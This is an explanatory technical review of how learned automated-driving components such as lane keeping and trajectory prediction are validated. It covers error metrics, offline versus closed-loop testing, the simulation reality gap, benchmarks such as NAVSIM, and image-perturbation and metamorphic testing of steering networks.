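# Validating learned driving components: what simulation and perturbation tests can and cannot show

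## Lane keeping, trajectory prediction and the ways they are tested

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. The standard classification, SAE J3016, has six levels, from no automation to full automation. Much of the software now consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Learned components often handle lane keeping (steering so that the vehicle stays within its lane) and trajectory prediction, which forecasts the future positions of other road users from their past motion and the map.

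A learned driving component has to be validated before deployment, which means gathering evidence that it is safe enough for its intended use. Road driving alone cannot supply this evidence because it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, according to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies. Developers therefore also test components on replayed recordings, altered camera images and simulated roads. It is hard to work out how far the results of these tests apply to a real car.

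### One camera frame, two designs

Suppose a car with a modular design is following a cyclist. Its front camera captures a frame, which is a grid of pixel values. Perception software turns the frame into a list of objects and road structures, such as the cyclist some metres ahead and two lane lines. Localization software estimates the car's own position. The prediction component uses the map and the cyclist's positions over the past few seconds to compute where the cyclist may be over the next few. Planning software picks a path and speed that stay clear of those positions, and control software converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the car moves, the camera captures the next frame from a slightly different place, and the sequence repeats.

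In a modular design, a tester can inspect what each module passes to the next. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) studied a small robot car that failed on an indoor obstacle course. When they bypassed the perception software and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the failures stopped, so the fault lay in perception. The drawback of the modular design is that errors in early modules carry into later ones and compound.

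An end-to-end network removes the handovers. The simplest well-known example is DAVE-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. It takes one image from a single forward camera and outputs one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The team used the inverse because the radius becomes infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive). The network has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters.

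To train it, the team recorded about 72 hours of people driving, paired each image with the driver's steering, and adjusted the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. Recordings of good driving contain few images of a car that has drifted towards the verge, and a network trained without such examples slowly leaves the road. So the team added images shifted and rotated to imitate a badly placed car, each with a steering label that would bring it back within two seconds. Steering was the only training signal, and nobody labelled lane markings or road edges.

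By 2020, DAVE-2's successor, PilotNet, output a three-dimensional path for a separate controller to follow, instead of a single steering angle. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that the same steering angle produces different paths on different cars, surfaces and road cambers. The angle also carries no information about where the car is heading next.

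Current systems are far larger and mix the two designs. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) describes stacks in which engineers train the stages jointly but can still inspect intermediate results. Alpamayo 1, an open model from NVIDIA, has 10 billion parameters, some 40,000 times as many as DAVE-2. It uses several camera views to produce a trajectory and a written reason for it, such as moving left to gain clearance from construction cones. This is NVIDIA's own description, and it leaves open whether the written reason determines the path.

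### Inputs, outputs and error measures

In the usual lane-keeping set-up, according to *Two is Better Than One* (2023), a single driving image goes in and a steering angle comes out, while the throttle can follow from the steering and the speed. The standard measure of the result is cross-track error, the sideways distance between the vehicle and the line it should follow. If successive waypoints mark the lane centre, *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) gives it as

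$$e = \lVert w \rVert \sin\theta_w$$

where *w* is the vector from one waypoint to the car and θ_w is the angle between *w* and the line to the next waypoint. Testers often reduce a whole run to its largest absolute value.

How much error is too much depends on the room available. With the car centred, the margin on each side is half the lane width minus half the vehicle width. For a simulated Tesla Model 3, mirrors included, Ghalan and colleagues calculate

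$$e_{\max} = \frac{w_{\text{lane}} - w_{\text{vehicle}}}{2} = \frac{3.500 - 2.164}{2} = 0.668 \text{ m}$$

The production cars in *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of commercial lane-keeping systems, had an error of around 0.15 m on gently curving roads in normal conditions.

*Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists three inputs to trajectory prediction: the past states of the road user in question, the past states of those around it, and a detailed map of lanes and traffic lights. Some newer systems work directly from raw sensor data. The output is a series of future positions. In the public dataset *Argoverse 2* (2023), each of the 250,000 scenarios lasts 11 seconds, sampled ten times a second. The component receives the first five seconds as input and has to forecast the remaining six.

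Displacement error is the distance between a predicted position and the position actually reached. Write ŷ_t for the predicted position at step *t*, y_t for the true one, and *T* for the last step. Average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are then

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T \rVert$$

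A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, and its past motion fits both. Prediction components therefore usually return *K* guesses, often six, and the common scores count only the best of them:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}^{(k)}_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k}\ \lVert \hat{y}^{(k)}_T - y_T \rVert$$

The definition of the "best" guess varies. Shi and colleagues describe it in words as the guess with the smallest endpoint error, but their formula for the average error uses the guess with the smallest average error. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture* (2024) also uses the smallest average error. The two rules can select different guesses.

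The choice of *K* matters much more. On the *Argoverse 2* leaderboard of December 2022, BANet, which won that year's challenge, had a final error of 4.61 m with one guess and 1.36 m with six. Its miss rate, the share of cases in which no guess ended within 2 m of the truth, fell from 60% to 19%. A best-of-six score is useful for checking whether any of the guesses was close to the truth, but it does not measure the error of the forecast a car would act on, because the car has to commit to a path before anyone can tell which guess was closest.

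### Testing without a specification

For hand-written code, a reviewer can take a requirement, find the lines that implement it and check them. Functional-safety practice relies on this. ISO 26262, the main standard for road-vehicle electronics, assigns requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can enumerate, and Ghalan and colleagues note that end-to-end networks fit that assumption badly. DAVE-2's parameters contain no line for "stay between the markings", and its designers could not draw a clean boundary between the layers that extract road features and the layers that steer. The PilotNet team called large networks "extremely complex rules-based systems in which the rules are learned" and regarded the loss of fine-grained explanation as a trade-off for performance.

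Most of the evidence therefore has to come from running the network and judging what it does. The rule that decides whether a test was passed or failed is the test oracle, and somebody has to choose it. The choices for lane keeping differ more than one might expect:

- For DAVE-2, a simulated run failed when the car was more than 1 m from the lane centre.
- For PilotNet, it failed when any wheel touched a lane boundary that human labellers had marked.
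- In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a run fails when its largest cross-track error exceeds a threshold *d*.
- The benchmark rule in *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) fails a run only after the car has spent two seconds more than 0.5 m from the centreline, and time inside intersections does not count.

A car that swings 0.9 m off centre for a second and a half passes the first rule and the last, but in the lane that Ghalan and colleagues used, it would have been more than 20 cm over the line. The benchmark checks separately whether the car left the drivable area, but the neighbouring lane is drivable too. A pass rate therefore means very little unless it is reported with its oracle, the rule that decides what counts as a pass.

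The oracle for prediction is what the road user went on to do. This looks more objective, but a recording shows only one of the possible futures. If a driver went straight but could just as easily have turned left, a confident forecast of a left turn counts as an error, even if it was reasonable at the time.

The other choice is where to test. An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. Test results from one domain are weak evidence of how the system will perform outside it. Ghalan and colleagues treat a simulated highway loop and a simulated urban arterial as two domains, following the vocabulary of ISO 34503, in which road type and road geometry are attributes of a domain. The arterial networks needed a larger input image to pass their driving tests, and the one for clear weather ended up with 50,944 neurons,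 compared with 5,152 for its highway counterpart.

Written domains use categories that people find natural, but a network may be sensitive to quite different things. Bojarski and colleagues tuned PilotNet on a closed demonstration course during an unusual spell of rain, shortly before the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. Performance declined when the sun came out, and the car failed to stay in its lanes when the fencing and banners around the course changed. A reasonable person writing down the domain of that demonstration would have thought of the weather, but probably not of the banners. Retraining on site with new data fixed both problems.

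### From recordings to public roads

In the simplest kind of test, called offline or open-loop, the tester feeds recorded inputs to the component and compares its outputs with the recorded truth. A wrong steering command doesn't affect the next frame, which comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the command moves the vehicle and so changes the next input, which means small errors can accumulate or cancel. Cross-track error in the full sense exists only in closed-loop tests. In its post on Alpamayo, NVIDIA says open-loop evaluation is no longer sufficient for models of that kind, though the company also supplies a closed-loop simulator.

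Closed-loop tests differ in how much of the experiment is physical:

| Test | Sensor data | Vehicle motion | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Recorded | None under the component's control | As recorded |
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated | Real | Partly or fully virtual |
| Mixed-reality | Real, plus virtual objects | Real | Real, plus virtual objects |
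| Closed track | Real | Real | Real, arranged by testers |
| Public road | Real | Real | Real, arranged by nobody |

Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual driving software and simulates everything it interacts with. A tester can repeat a near-collision a thousand times without risk. Each run uses one scenario, which describes a road, its conditions and the behaviour of road users over a short time. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds a physical part, such as the car's control computer, but still gives it simulated inputs.

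Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco set up the tests in the middle rows of the table using their robot car. Four infrared cameras tracked the car's position 100 times a second, and a simulator placed a virtual copy of the car at the same spot on a virtual copy of the track. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the driving software received only the simulator's images, while the physical car carried out its commands. The tests therefore included real motors, tyres and delays, but not real camera noise or lighting.

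In the mixed-reality tests, the images came from the car's own camera and the simulator added only the obstacles, which software overlaid using a transparency mask. With the depth sensor, the software compared the real and virtual distances at each pixel and kept the nearer one, so a virtual box hid the real wall behind it. The car could hit a virtual box without being damaged.

Closed-track tests use a real car in real surroundings, but the testers still decide what the car will meet, unlike on a public road. Within a day in 2016, the PilotNet group moved from testing on the private roads of its office complex to a twisty, poorly paved public road next to the complex, with a safety driver ready to take over.

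The table's labels do not fit every experiment. DAVE-2's own simulator, for example, fits no row. It took real video, covering about three hours and 100 miles, and warped each frame to show what the camera would have recorded had the network been steering. The pixels were real, but the motion was simulated and the loop was closed. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues recommend dropping the single label and stating separately whether each of six parts of the experiment is real: the scenario, other road users, perception, localization, the vehicle's physical response, and the computer with its driving software. They also caution that a physical run with a scaled-down car does not by itself establish anything about a full-size one.

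### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding real one. Part of it comes from sensing, because rendered images lack the noise and lighting of real ones, and part comes from actuation, because the simulated vehicle responds differently from the physical one. Either can change how the driving system behaves, and therefore whether it passes the test.

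A simulation test can be wrong in two ways. False confidence, the dangerous error, is a simulated pass where the real system fails. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not occur in reality, and it wastes engineering time because people try to fix the car when the defect is in the simulator. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco found both errors in the same set of indoor runs.

In mid-2019, the PilotNet group's networks were scoring better and better in its video-based simulator but driving less stably on the road. The simulator, a descendant of DAVE-2's, warped recorded frames as if the world were flat, which bent poles and trees. The training images contained the same distortions, and the networks had learned to use them to follow the path of the human who had recorded the video instead of the road. The first hint was that networks trained only to stay in lane performed perfect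 lane changes whenever the recording contained one.

To confirm the suspicion, Bojarski and colleagues recorded a stretch of the Garden State Parkway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A sound network should steer to the centre in simulations of both recordings. The team measured the artefacts' influence from 0% (none) to 100% (the network copies the human's offset exactly), and networks tuned for high simulator scores often exceeded 50%. After the team switched the training target from the human's path to the labelled lane centre, the figure fell below 5%, and the cars drove well again on the road.

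Robustness is easy to confuse with fidelity. A driving system is robust if its behaviour stays stable when the inputs change, while fidelity is how accurately a simulation reproduces selected properties of the real thing. A network that holds its lane through a thousand artificially fogged images is robust to that artificial fog, but whether it would hold its lane in real fog also depends on the fidelity of the images.

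Two images can also look much alike and still produce different steering. Ghalan and colleagues generated fog with a textbook formula and compared the images with fog rendered by CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The images matched fairly well, with an R² of 0.848 over the road area, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, and they abandoned the formula. Formulas for night-time images failed in the same way. Both kinds of fog were synthetic, so the comparison does not show how the network would respond to real fog.

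## Tests on recorded data, and whether they predict driving performance

To score a lane-keeping network on recorded data, a tester runs it on the frames of a human drive and compares each steering command with the one the driver gave at that moment. The usual summary is the mean absolute error over *n* frames,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i|$$

where θ_i is the driver's steering angle at frame *i* and θ̂_i is the network's. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, ran three public steering networks on 5,614 frames of dashboard video and found average errors between 0.9° and 1.4°. For a prediction component, the tester computes displacement errors. For an end-to-end system that outputs a path, the tester measures the distance between that path and the one the human drove.

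These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but a low error can go with bad driving.

### What a recording leaves out

Tests on recorded data don't show how small errors compound on the road. If a steering error leaves a car pointing 1° away from the direction of its lane, then after 40 m, or two seconds at 72 km/h, the car has moved 0.7 m sideways. That is slightly more than the 0.668 m of room that Ghalan and colleagues calculated for their simulated Tesla. In an offline test, the tester sees the same small error on every frame and no drift. Offline scores can also underrate a network that wobbles but always steers back, since it may drive safely despite a mediocre offline error. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that open-loop tests cannot measure this ability to recover.

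Other road users in a recording do not react to the component under test. If the component would have braked hard, the car behind still follows at the distance it kept from the human driver. If the component would have pushed into a gap, the traffic does not slow down to let it in.

A driving component also brings the vehicle into states that the recording does not contain, such as the off-centre positions that DAVE-2's designers had to imitate with shifted images. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an offline test scores a system on the states an expert visited, while a closed-loop test scores it on the states its own driving produces. The survey adds that a planned path, like a forecast, scores worse if it differs from what the human did, even when it is a valid alternative.

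### Two forecasts over six time steps

Averaging forecast errors causes problems even in tests on recorded data, before the component drives a car. Suppose a prediction component forecasts the position of a car 30 m ahead in the next lane at six steps, half a second apart. At the fourth step, the car begins to cut in. Forecast A includes the cut-in but places the car 1 m too far ahead at every step. Forecast B keeps the car in its own lane, so it is exact until the cut-in begins.

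| Error (m) at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Forecast B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

B is the better forecast by average displacement error. But a planner that uses A accounts for the cut-in and only leaves a gap 1 m shorter than planned, which is harmless at this distance. A planner that uses B keeps its speed while the other car moves in front. A car that starts in the middle of its lane and moves 2.5 m sideways has about 1.8 m of its 2.2 m width over the line, given the lane and vehicle widths that Ghalan and colleagues used.

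Final displacement error ranks these two forecasts correctly, but only because the danger comes at the end. If the other car had instead stayed in its lane and pulled away faster than expected, with the same six errors measured along the road, both scores would be the same as B's, but the mistake would not matter. Displacement error doesn't measure the direction of an error or whether it lies in the automated car's path.

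A best-of-six score can be even more misleading. If the component behind forecast B had also predicted the cut-in exactly, but given that prediction a probability of only 2%, its best-of-six error would be zero, and a planner that acts on the most probable prediction would still drive on.

### Prediction error and driving in simulation

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) put eight prediction components into a simulated car and checked whether it drove better with those that had lower prediction errors. The components ranged from a rule that every road user keeps its current speed to neural networks such as HiVT and LaneGCN. The team had chosen ten, but two were too slow for closed-loop tests. The simulator, SUMMIT, is based on CARLA and models dense traffic in which road users respond to each other.

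Each component worked with two planners. RVO is a simple planner that avoids the forecast positions and ignores uncertainty. DESPOT plans for a range of outcomes and accounts for how other road users may respond to the car. Each experiment ran every component through 50 scenarios. The driving score averaged safety (how rarely the car came within 1 m of somebody), speed and smoothness.

Tran and colleagues measured prediction error in two ways. Static error is the error on recordings, here 59,944 scenarios split between training and validation. Dynamic error uses the same formula, but on the forecasts the component makes while driving. The recordings and the driving tests came from the same simulator, so differences between real and simulated traffic cannot explain any mismatch between the two errors.

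Static error had no significant correlation with driving performance. With DESPOT, the car even tended to drive better when the component had a larger static error, though eight components are too few to establish that trend. Dynamic error correlated much more strongly with driving performance and, as expected, lower error went with better driving. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to the "dynamics gap". A component's forecasts change how the automated car drives, which changes how nearby road users behave, which changes what the component has to predict. In a recording, the car's motion is fixed, so the forecasts can't have these effects.

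They report that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch between static error and driving performance with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. A perfect error measure would have a correlation of −1 with driving performance, since less error should mean better driving. The published figures imply that replacing static error with dynamic error changed the correlation from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT.

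I would not read the percentages as exclusive shares.

By the same method, scoring the best of several guesses instead of a single one accounts for 70% of the mismatch with RVO, and the two shares add up to well over 100%. A tester can measure dynamic error only by letting the component drive, so it does not save the effort of a closed-loop test.

Computing time also affected driving performance, though displacement error on a recording does not measure it. When the simulator ran in real time, the DESPOT planner drove best with the constant-speed rule, which takes 1 millisecond and scored 0.753. HiVT takes 24 milliseconds and scored 0.616. When the planner had thirty times as long to compute, HiVT scored 0.753 and the gap between the two almost closed.

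Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, ran a similar comparison with newer components and found a mismatch that the dynamics gap cannot explain. They used nuPlan, a simulator built on more than 1,300 hours of real driving logs, and chose 50 15-second scenes in which the car had to interact with other road users, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. The simulator replayed the other road users' recorded motion whatever the car did, so that every component faced the same traffic.

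One of the two planners, MPCC, acts only on the most probable forecast. The other, RBMPCC, is a contingency planner, which keeps several plans for different forecasts until it becomes clearer which forecast is right. The table gives the average best-of-six error on recordings and the nuPlan driving score, for which 1 is the best value.

| Prediction component | Error on recordings (m) | Score with MPCC | Score with RBMPCC |
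|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple motion rules | 2.23–3.89 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

With MPCC, simple motion rules matched the driving performance of the best learned components in the table, although their errors were more than three times as large. The rules ranked last with RBMPCC, so accuracy mattered there, but driving performance declined only once the average error during the simulation reached about 1.3 m. By comparison, the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard differ by less than 15 cm.

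MTR-Mini is a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters. It was 4 cm less accurate on recordings, but with the RBMPCC planner it collided in one scene out of 50, while the full model collided in four. A difference of three scenes is weak evidence that the smaller model is safer, but it gives developers reason to doubt that the extra accuracy on recordings justifies a model seven times the size. The planner made a larger difference, since even with perfect forecasts MPCC collided in six scenes and RBMPCC in one.

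The traffic was replayed, so other road users' reactions cannot have caused these changes in rank. Bouzidi and colleagues point to forecasts that change abruptly between time steps. Autobot's forecasts shifted about twice as much between steps as MTR's, and MPCC drove jerkily with them because it had to keep replanning. Tran and colleagues, using different planners, had found only a weak link between this kind of consistency and driving performance. RBMPCC was also less sensitive to it than MPCC, so the importance of consistent forecasts may depend greatly on the planner.

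### NAVSIM and other approximations

Some newer offline tests replace distance from the human's path with a check of what would happen if the car followed its own plan. In NAVSIM, the system under test sees real recorded sensor data and plans a path for the next four seconds. The benchmark moves the car along that path while the other road users replay their recorded motion. The score is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

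where *NC* stands for no at-fault collision, *DAC* for staying in the drivable area, *TTC* for time to collision, *EP* for progress along the route and *C* for comfort. Because the first two terms multiply the rest, an at-fault collision can reduce the whole score to zero. A system that planned on forecast B would lose points here, as the replayed car would cut in across its planned path.

*NAVSIM* (2024) compared this score with closed-loop results in nuPlan and found that it correlated with them better than nuPlan's own open-loop score did. Shortening the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4 raised the correlation further, as expected if errors build up over time. Replacing the replayed traffic with reactive vehicles made little difference. This seems at odds with Tran and colleagues' emphasis on interaction, but nuPlan's reactive vehicles followed a simple driver model, and SUMMIT's traffic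 was much denser.

NAVSIM still starts every test from where the human driver was. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced a second version of the benchmark, notes that the first version therefore does not detect compounding errors. It also does not detect causal confusion, in which a network relies on cues that merely accompany the driver's actions.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for 15 end-to-end systems to test how well NAVSIM scores carry over to a different closed-loop benchmark. Eight of the systems had scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, which tests systems on 220 short routes in CARLA with reactive traffic. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the systems in the same order.

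Plain distance from the human's path was a far worse predictor of the closed-loop score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two across seven systems, but recalculating it from the values they print gives −0.14. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

The correlation of 0.90 is high, but it comes from eight systems whose closed-loop scores range widely, from 46 to 89 out of 100. It shows that NAVSIM can separate weak designs from strong ones. Developers more often have to choose between two similar candidates, and NAVSIM ranked those less reliably. DriveSuprim beat SparseDriveV2 by 93.5 to 92.0 on NAVSIM but lost by 83 to 89 on Bench2Drive. Repeated runs of the same system on Bench2Drive can also differ by about five points, and most published scores come from single runs.

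The largest disagreement was over SafeDrive, which had the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores of the eight systems but came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, because Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving, but their own data make this doubtful. SafeDrive had the third-best progress score, ahead of two systems that beat it in closed loop, and the scoring protocol they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it from the main score.

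Progress predicted the closed-loop score better than the collision term did (0.83 against 0.45). But collision scores varied little, since all eight systems scored at least 97.8, so this result does not show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress.

Bench2Drive is a simulation, so the study provides no direct evidence about real roads. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) also questions whether Bench2Drive's comfort check, which was designed for other benchmarks, still measures what it should. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* treats NAVSIM-style scores as proxy evidence and recommends reporting at least one test on real logs together with one closed-loop test in which traffic reacts.

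### Larger models of the same kind

Offline scores look more reliable when the models being compared differ only in scale. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained one type of model at many sizes on 447,000 hours of human driving collected at Waymo. They then ran the models in 30-second simulated scenarios, in which some road users replayed their recorded motion and others reacted. As training compute increased, the offline loss (the error that training minimizes) and the number of failed scenarios fell along similar curves.

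A scenario counted as failed if the car collided or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The two progress conditions measure how closely the car imitates a person, as does the training loss, so some of the agreement between loss and failures follows from how failure was defined. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a comparable trend in another simulator, GPUDrive, where collisions and off-road driving decreased with more training data. For models that learned by imitation, the gains levelled off at around 20,000 scenes.

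Wang and colleagues cite the Waymo study by Baniodeh and colleagues as showing that offline loss tracks closed-loop failure within one architecture family but not across families. Baniodeh and colleagues tested this only within one family. They cite earlier studies that found poor agreement between the two measures across different models, and suggest that differences in architecture, size and training objective confounded those comparisons.

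A likely explanation is that a larger model of the same kind makes fewer errors of every sort, so the average error falls along with the dangerous errors. Two different architectures can have the same average error but a different mix of errors, like forecasts A and B. Even within a family, lower offline error doesn't always mean better driving. MTR and MTR-Mini share an architecture, and the one with the larger offline error drove at least as well. But their offline errors differed by only 4 cm, whereas the Waymo models spanned several orders of magnitude in training compute.

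### Lane keeping: a result and its replication

The best-known comparison for lane keeping is by Ul Haq and colleagues, who reported results for two networks in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and later added a third. They connected the networks to PreScan, a commercial simulator, and varied the road, weather, vehicle and surroundings. In the offline test, each network processed images from a drive it had not steered, and the team averaged its steering error over the scenario. In the closed-loop test, the network steered, and the team measured how far the car strayed from the lane centre, counting 1.5 m as leaving the lane.

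Every large offline error corresponded to a severe lane departure in the closed-loop test, but many lane departures occurred without a large offline error. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which an offline test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found none that predicted agreement between the two tests with a probability above 71%. They concluded that offline results cannot be used to reduce closed-loop testing.

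A later replication came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested two of the same network designs, Autumn and Chauffeur, on a radio-controlled car on an 11 m track and in a simulation of that car and track. The researchers provoked failures by corrupting the camera images. They examined only the three seconds before the car left the road, and compared each steering command with the human's command for the most similar training image.

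In simulation, the offline and closed-loop verdicts agreed in 94% of runs for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% and 86%. Most of the disagreements on the physical car were safe runs with large offline errors. In one, the human driver had corrected the car's course after taking a bend too fast, while the network steered straight.

The two results are compatible because the studies averaged over different frames. Take a 60-second run in which a network is 1° off for 57 seconds and 10° off for the last three, after which the car leaves the road. The average over the whole run is

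$$\frac{57 \times 1° + 3 \times 10°}{60} = 1.45°$$

which is below the 2.5° that both studies used as the limit for an offline failure. Over the last three seconds the average is 10°, and the run fails clearly. When the replication team averaged over whole runs as the original study had done, the offline test missed all of Autumn's failures and 44% of Chauffeur's.

The studies also used different images. Ul Haq and colleagues tested the networks offline on images from a well-driven car, which do not include the views a network gets once it has begun to drift. The replication included those views because it used frames from the network's own drive. Corrupted images also tend to cause large errors immediately, so the resulting failures are easier to find in individual frames than failures that build up from a slight bias.

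The replication therefore shows that steering errors are usually visible in the frames just before a failure, which helps engineers find the cause. Testers still need to run the drive, because they can't tell which three seconds to examine until the car has left the road.

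## Changing the camera image: perturbation tests of lane keeping

In the replication of the lane-keeping comparison, researchers corrupted the camera images to provoke failures. Testers also use this technique on its own. They take a network that keeps its lane on clear images, apply a perturbation (a controlled change to its input, such as artificial fog), and check whether it still keeps its lane. They don't have to wait for real fog, and they can repeat the test exactly. The result depends heavily on which perturbations they choose, how strong they make them, and what they count as a failure.

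### How a perturbation test works

The tester first chooses a transformation. The simplest are arithmetic on pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A brightness change adds a constant to every pixel, a contrast change multiplies every pixel by a constant, and a blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. Other transformations draw snowflakes on the image, shift it, or cover parts of it with black rectangles.

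The tester then checks that a person could still drive from the altered image. Suppose the asphalt has a pixel value of 100 and the lane line has 200. With α = 1.2 they become 120 and 240, so the line stands out more. With α = 3 both values exceed the maximum of 255, so both turn white and the line disappears. If a network leaves the lane on that image, the test has not exposed a weakness, because no driver could have seen the line either.

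The tester then chooses the intensities, usually a handful of steps below the point at which the road becomes unreadable. In an offline test, the tester applies each step to recorded frames. In a closed-loop test, software alters each simulated frame before passing it to the network, whose command then moves the car. In both tests, the tester also runs the network on the unaltered images, because if the car leaves the lane in clear conditions, its failure in fog can't be attributed to the fog.

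*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes an open-source tool that automates these steps. In its simplest closed-loop mode, the tool starts each perturbation at a low intensity and raises the intensity until the car fails, to find the mildest setting that causes a failure.

### Judging steering without a correct answer

In a closed-loop test, the tester can see whether the car leaves its lane. On a recording the car goes nowhere, so the tester needs another rule. Metamorphic testing supplies one by comparing two outputs of the same network. If only the weather in the image changes, the steering should barely change:

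$$|\hat{\theta}(\tau(x)) - \hat{\theta}(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the original image, τ(*x*) is the transformed image, θ̂ is the network's steering angle and ε is the tolerance. Testers can apply the rule without specifying what good driving is or having a person label the foggy image.

*DeepTest* (2017) brought the idea to steering networks. The team behind it tested three networks that had placed well in a public competition run by Udacity, an online-education company, and made fog and rain by stacking Photoshop filters. Their version of the rule compares the output on the transformed image with the human driver's angle θ_i:

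$$(\hat{\theta}^{\tau}_i - \theta_i)^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}$$

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester picks λ, and the number of faults across the three networks depends heavily on that choice.

| λ | Faults in fog | Faults in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

Every row uses the same networks and images. The team used λ = 5 for its main results, but the recordings give no reason to prefer that value over the others. To justify a tolerance, a tester would have to know how much steering error would take the car out of its lane. That depends on the car's speed, the lane width and how quickly the car corrects itself, which are all properties of a closed-loop drive.

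The rule also makes the test easier for a worse network to pass, because the tolerance grows with the network's error. Of the three networks, Epoch had twice the mean squared error of Rambo (0.10 against 0.05), so its angle could differ from the human's by 1.4 times as much before the test recorded a fault.

The totals can also mislead because one network can account for most of the faults. Rambo produced 4,112 of the 4,448 fog faults at λ = 5. Fog has the higher total in the table, but the third network, Chauffeur, had more faults in rain (650) than in fog (201).

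*DeepRoad* (2018) criticized Photoshop rain as unrealistic and instead used a learned image translation model trained on YouTube footage of heavy snow and rain. Its rule directly compares the network's outputs for the original and altered images, but the results also depend heavily on the tolerance. In artificial snow, Chauffeur was inconsistent on 4,839 frames with a tolerance of 10° and on 653 with 40°.

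For another network, Autumn, the count in artificial rain was 5,279 at every tolerance from 10° to 40°, so the steering on all those frames had changed by more than 40°. *DeepRoad* suggests that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible explanation is that the generator converted each image separately, while Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent motion of pixels between successive images. If the artificial rain changed at random from one frame to the next, the flow would be meaningless, and the test would have measured Autumn's response to flicker rather than to rain.

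The assumption behind the metamorphic rule is doubtful for some transformations. The *DeepTest* team expected small shifts and rotations to leave the steering almost unchanged, but DAVE-2's designers trained their network to steer back when it received a shifted image. A network trained this way can violate the rule when it behaves as intended. The *DeepTest* team filtered out single transformations that raised the average error too far, then reviewed the remaining reports by hand and judged 130 of 6,339 to be false. They call this review subjective and approximate.

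The rule can also pass a useless network. One that ignores the camera and always steers straight ahead is perfectly consistent in any weather.

### Thirty-two perturbations in two simulators

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, ran perturbation tests in closed loop on a much larger scale. Their literature search returned 2,943 papers. They worked through these in order of citations and recency until ten studies in a row added nothing new, and found 38 perturbations, of which they kept 32. They dropped rotation, shearing, reflection and two generative methods because these can produce invalid driving images, and zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per image, when a simulator running at 30 frames a second allows only 33.3.

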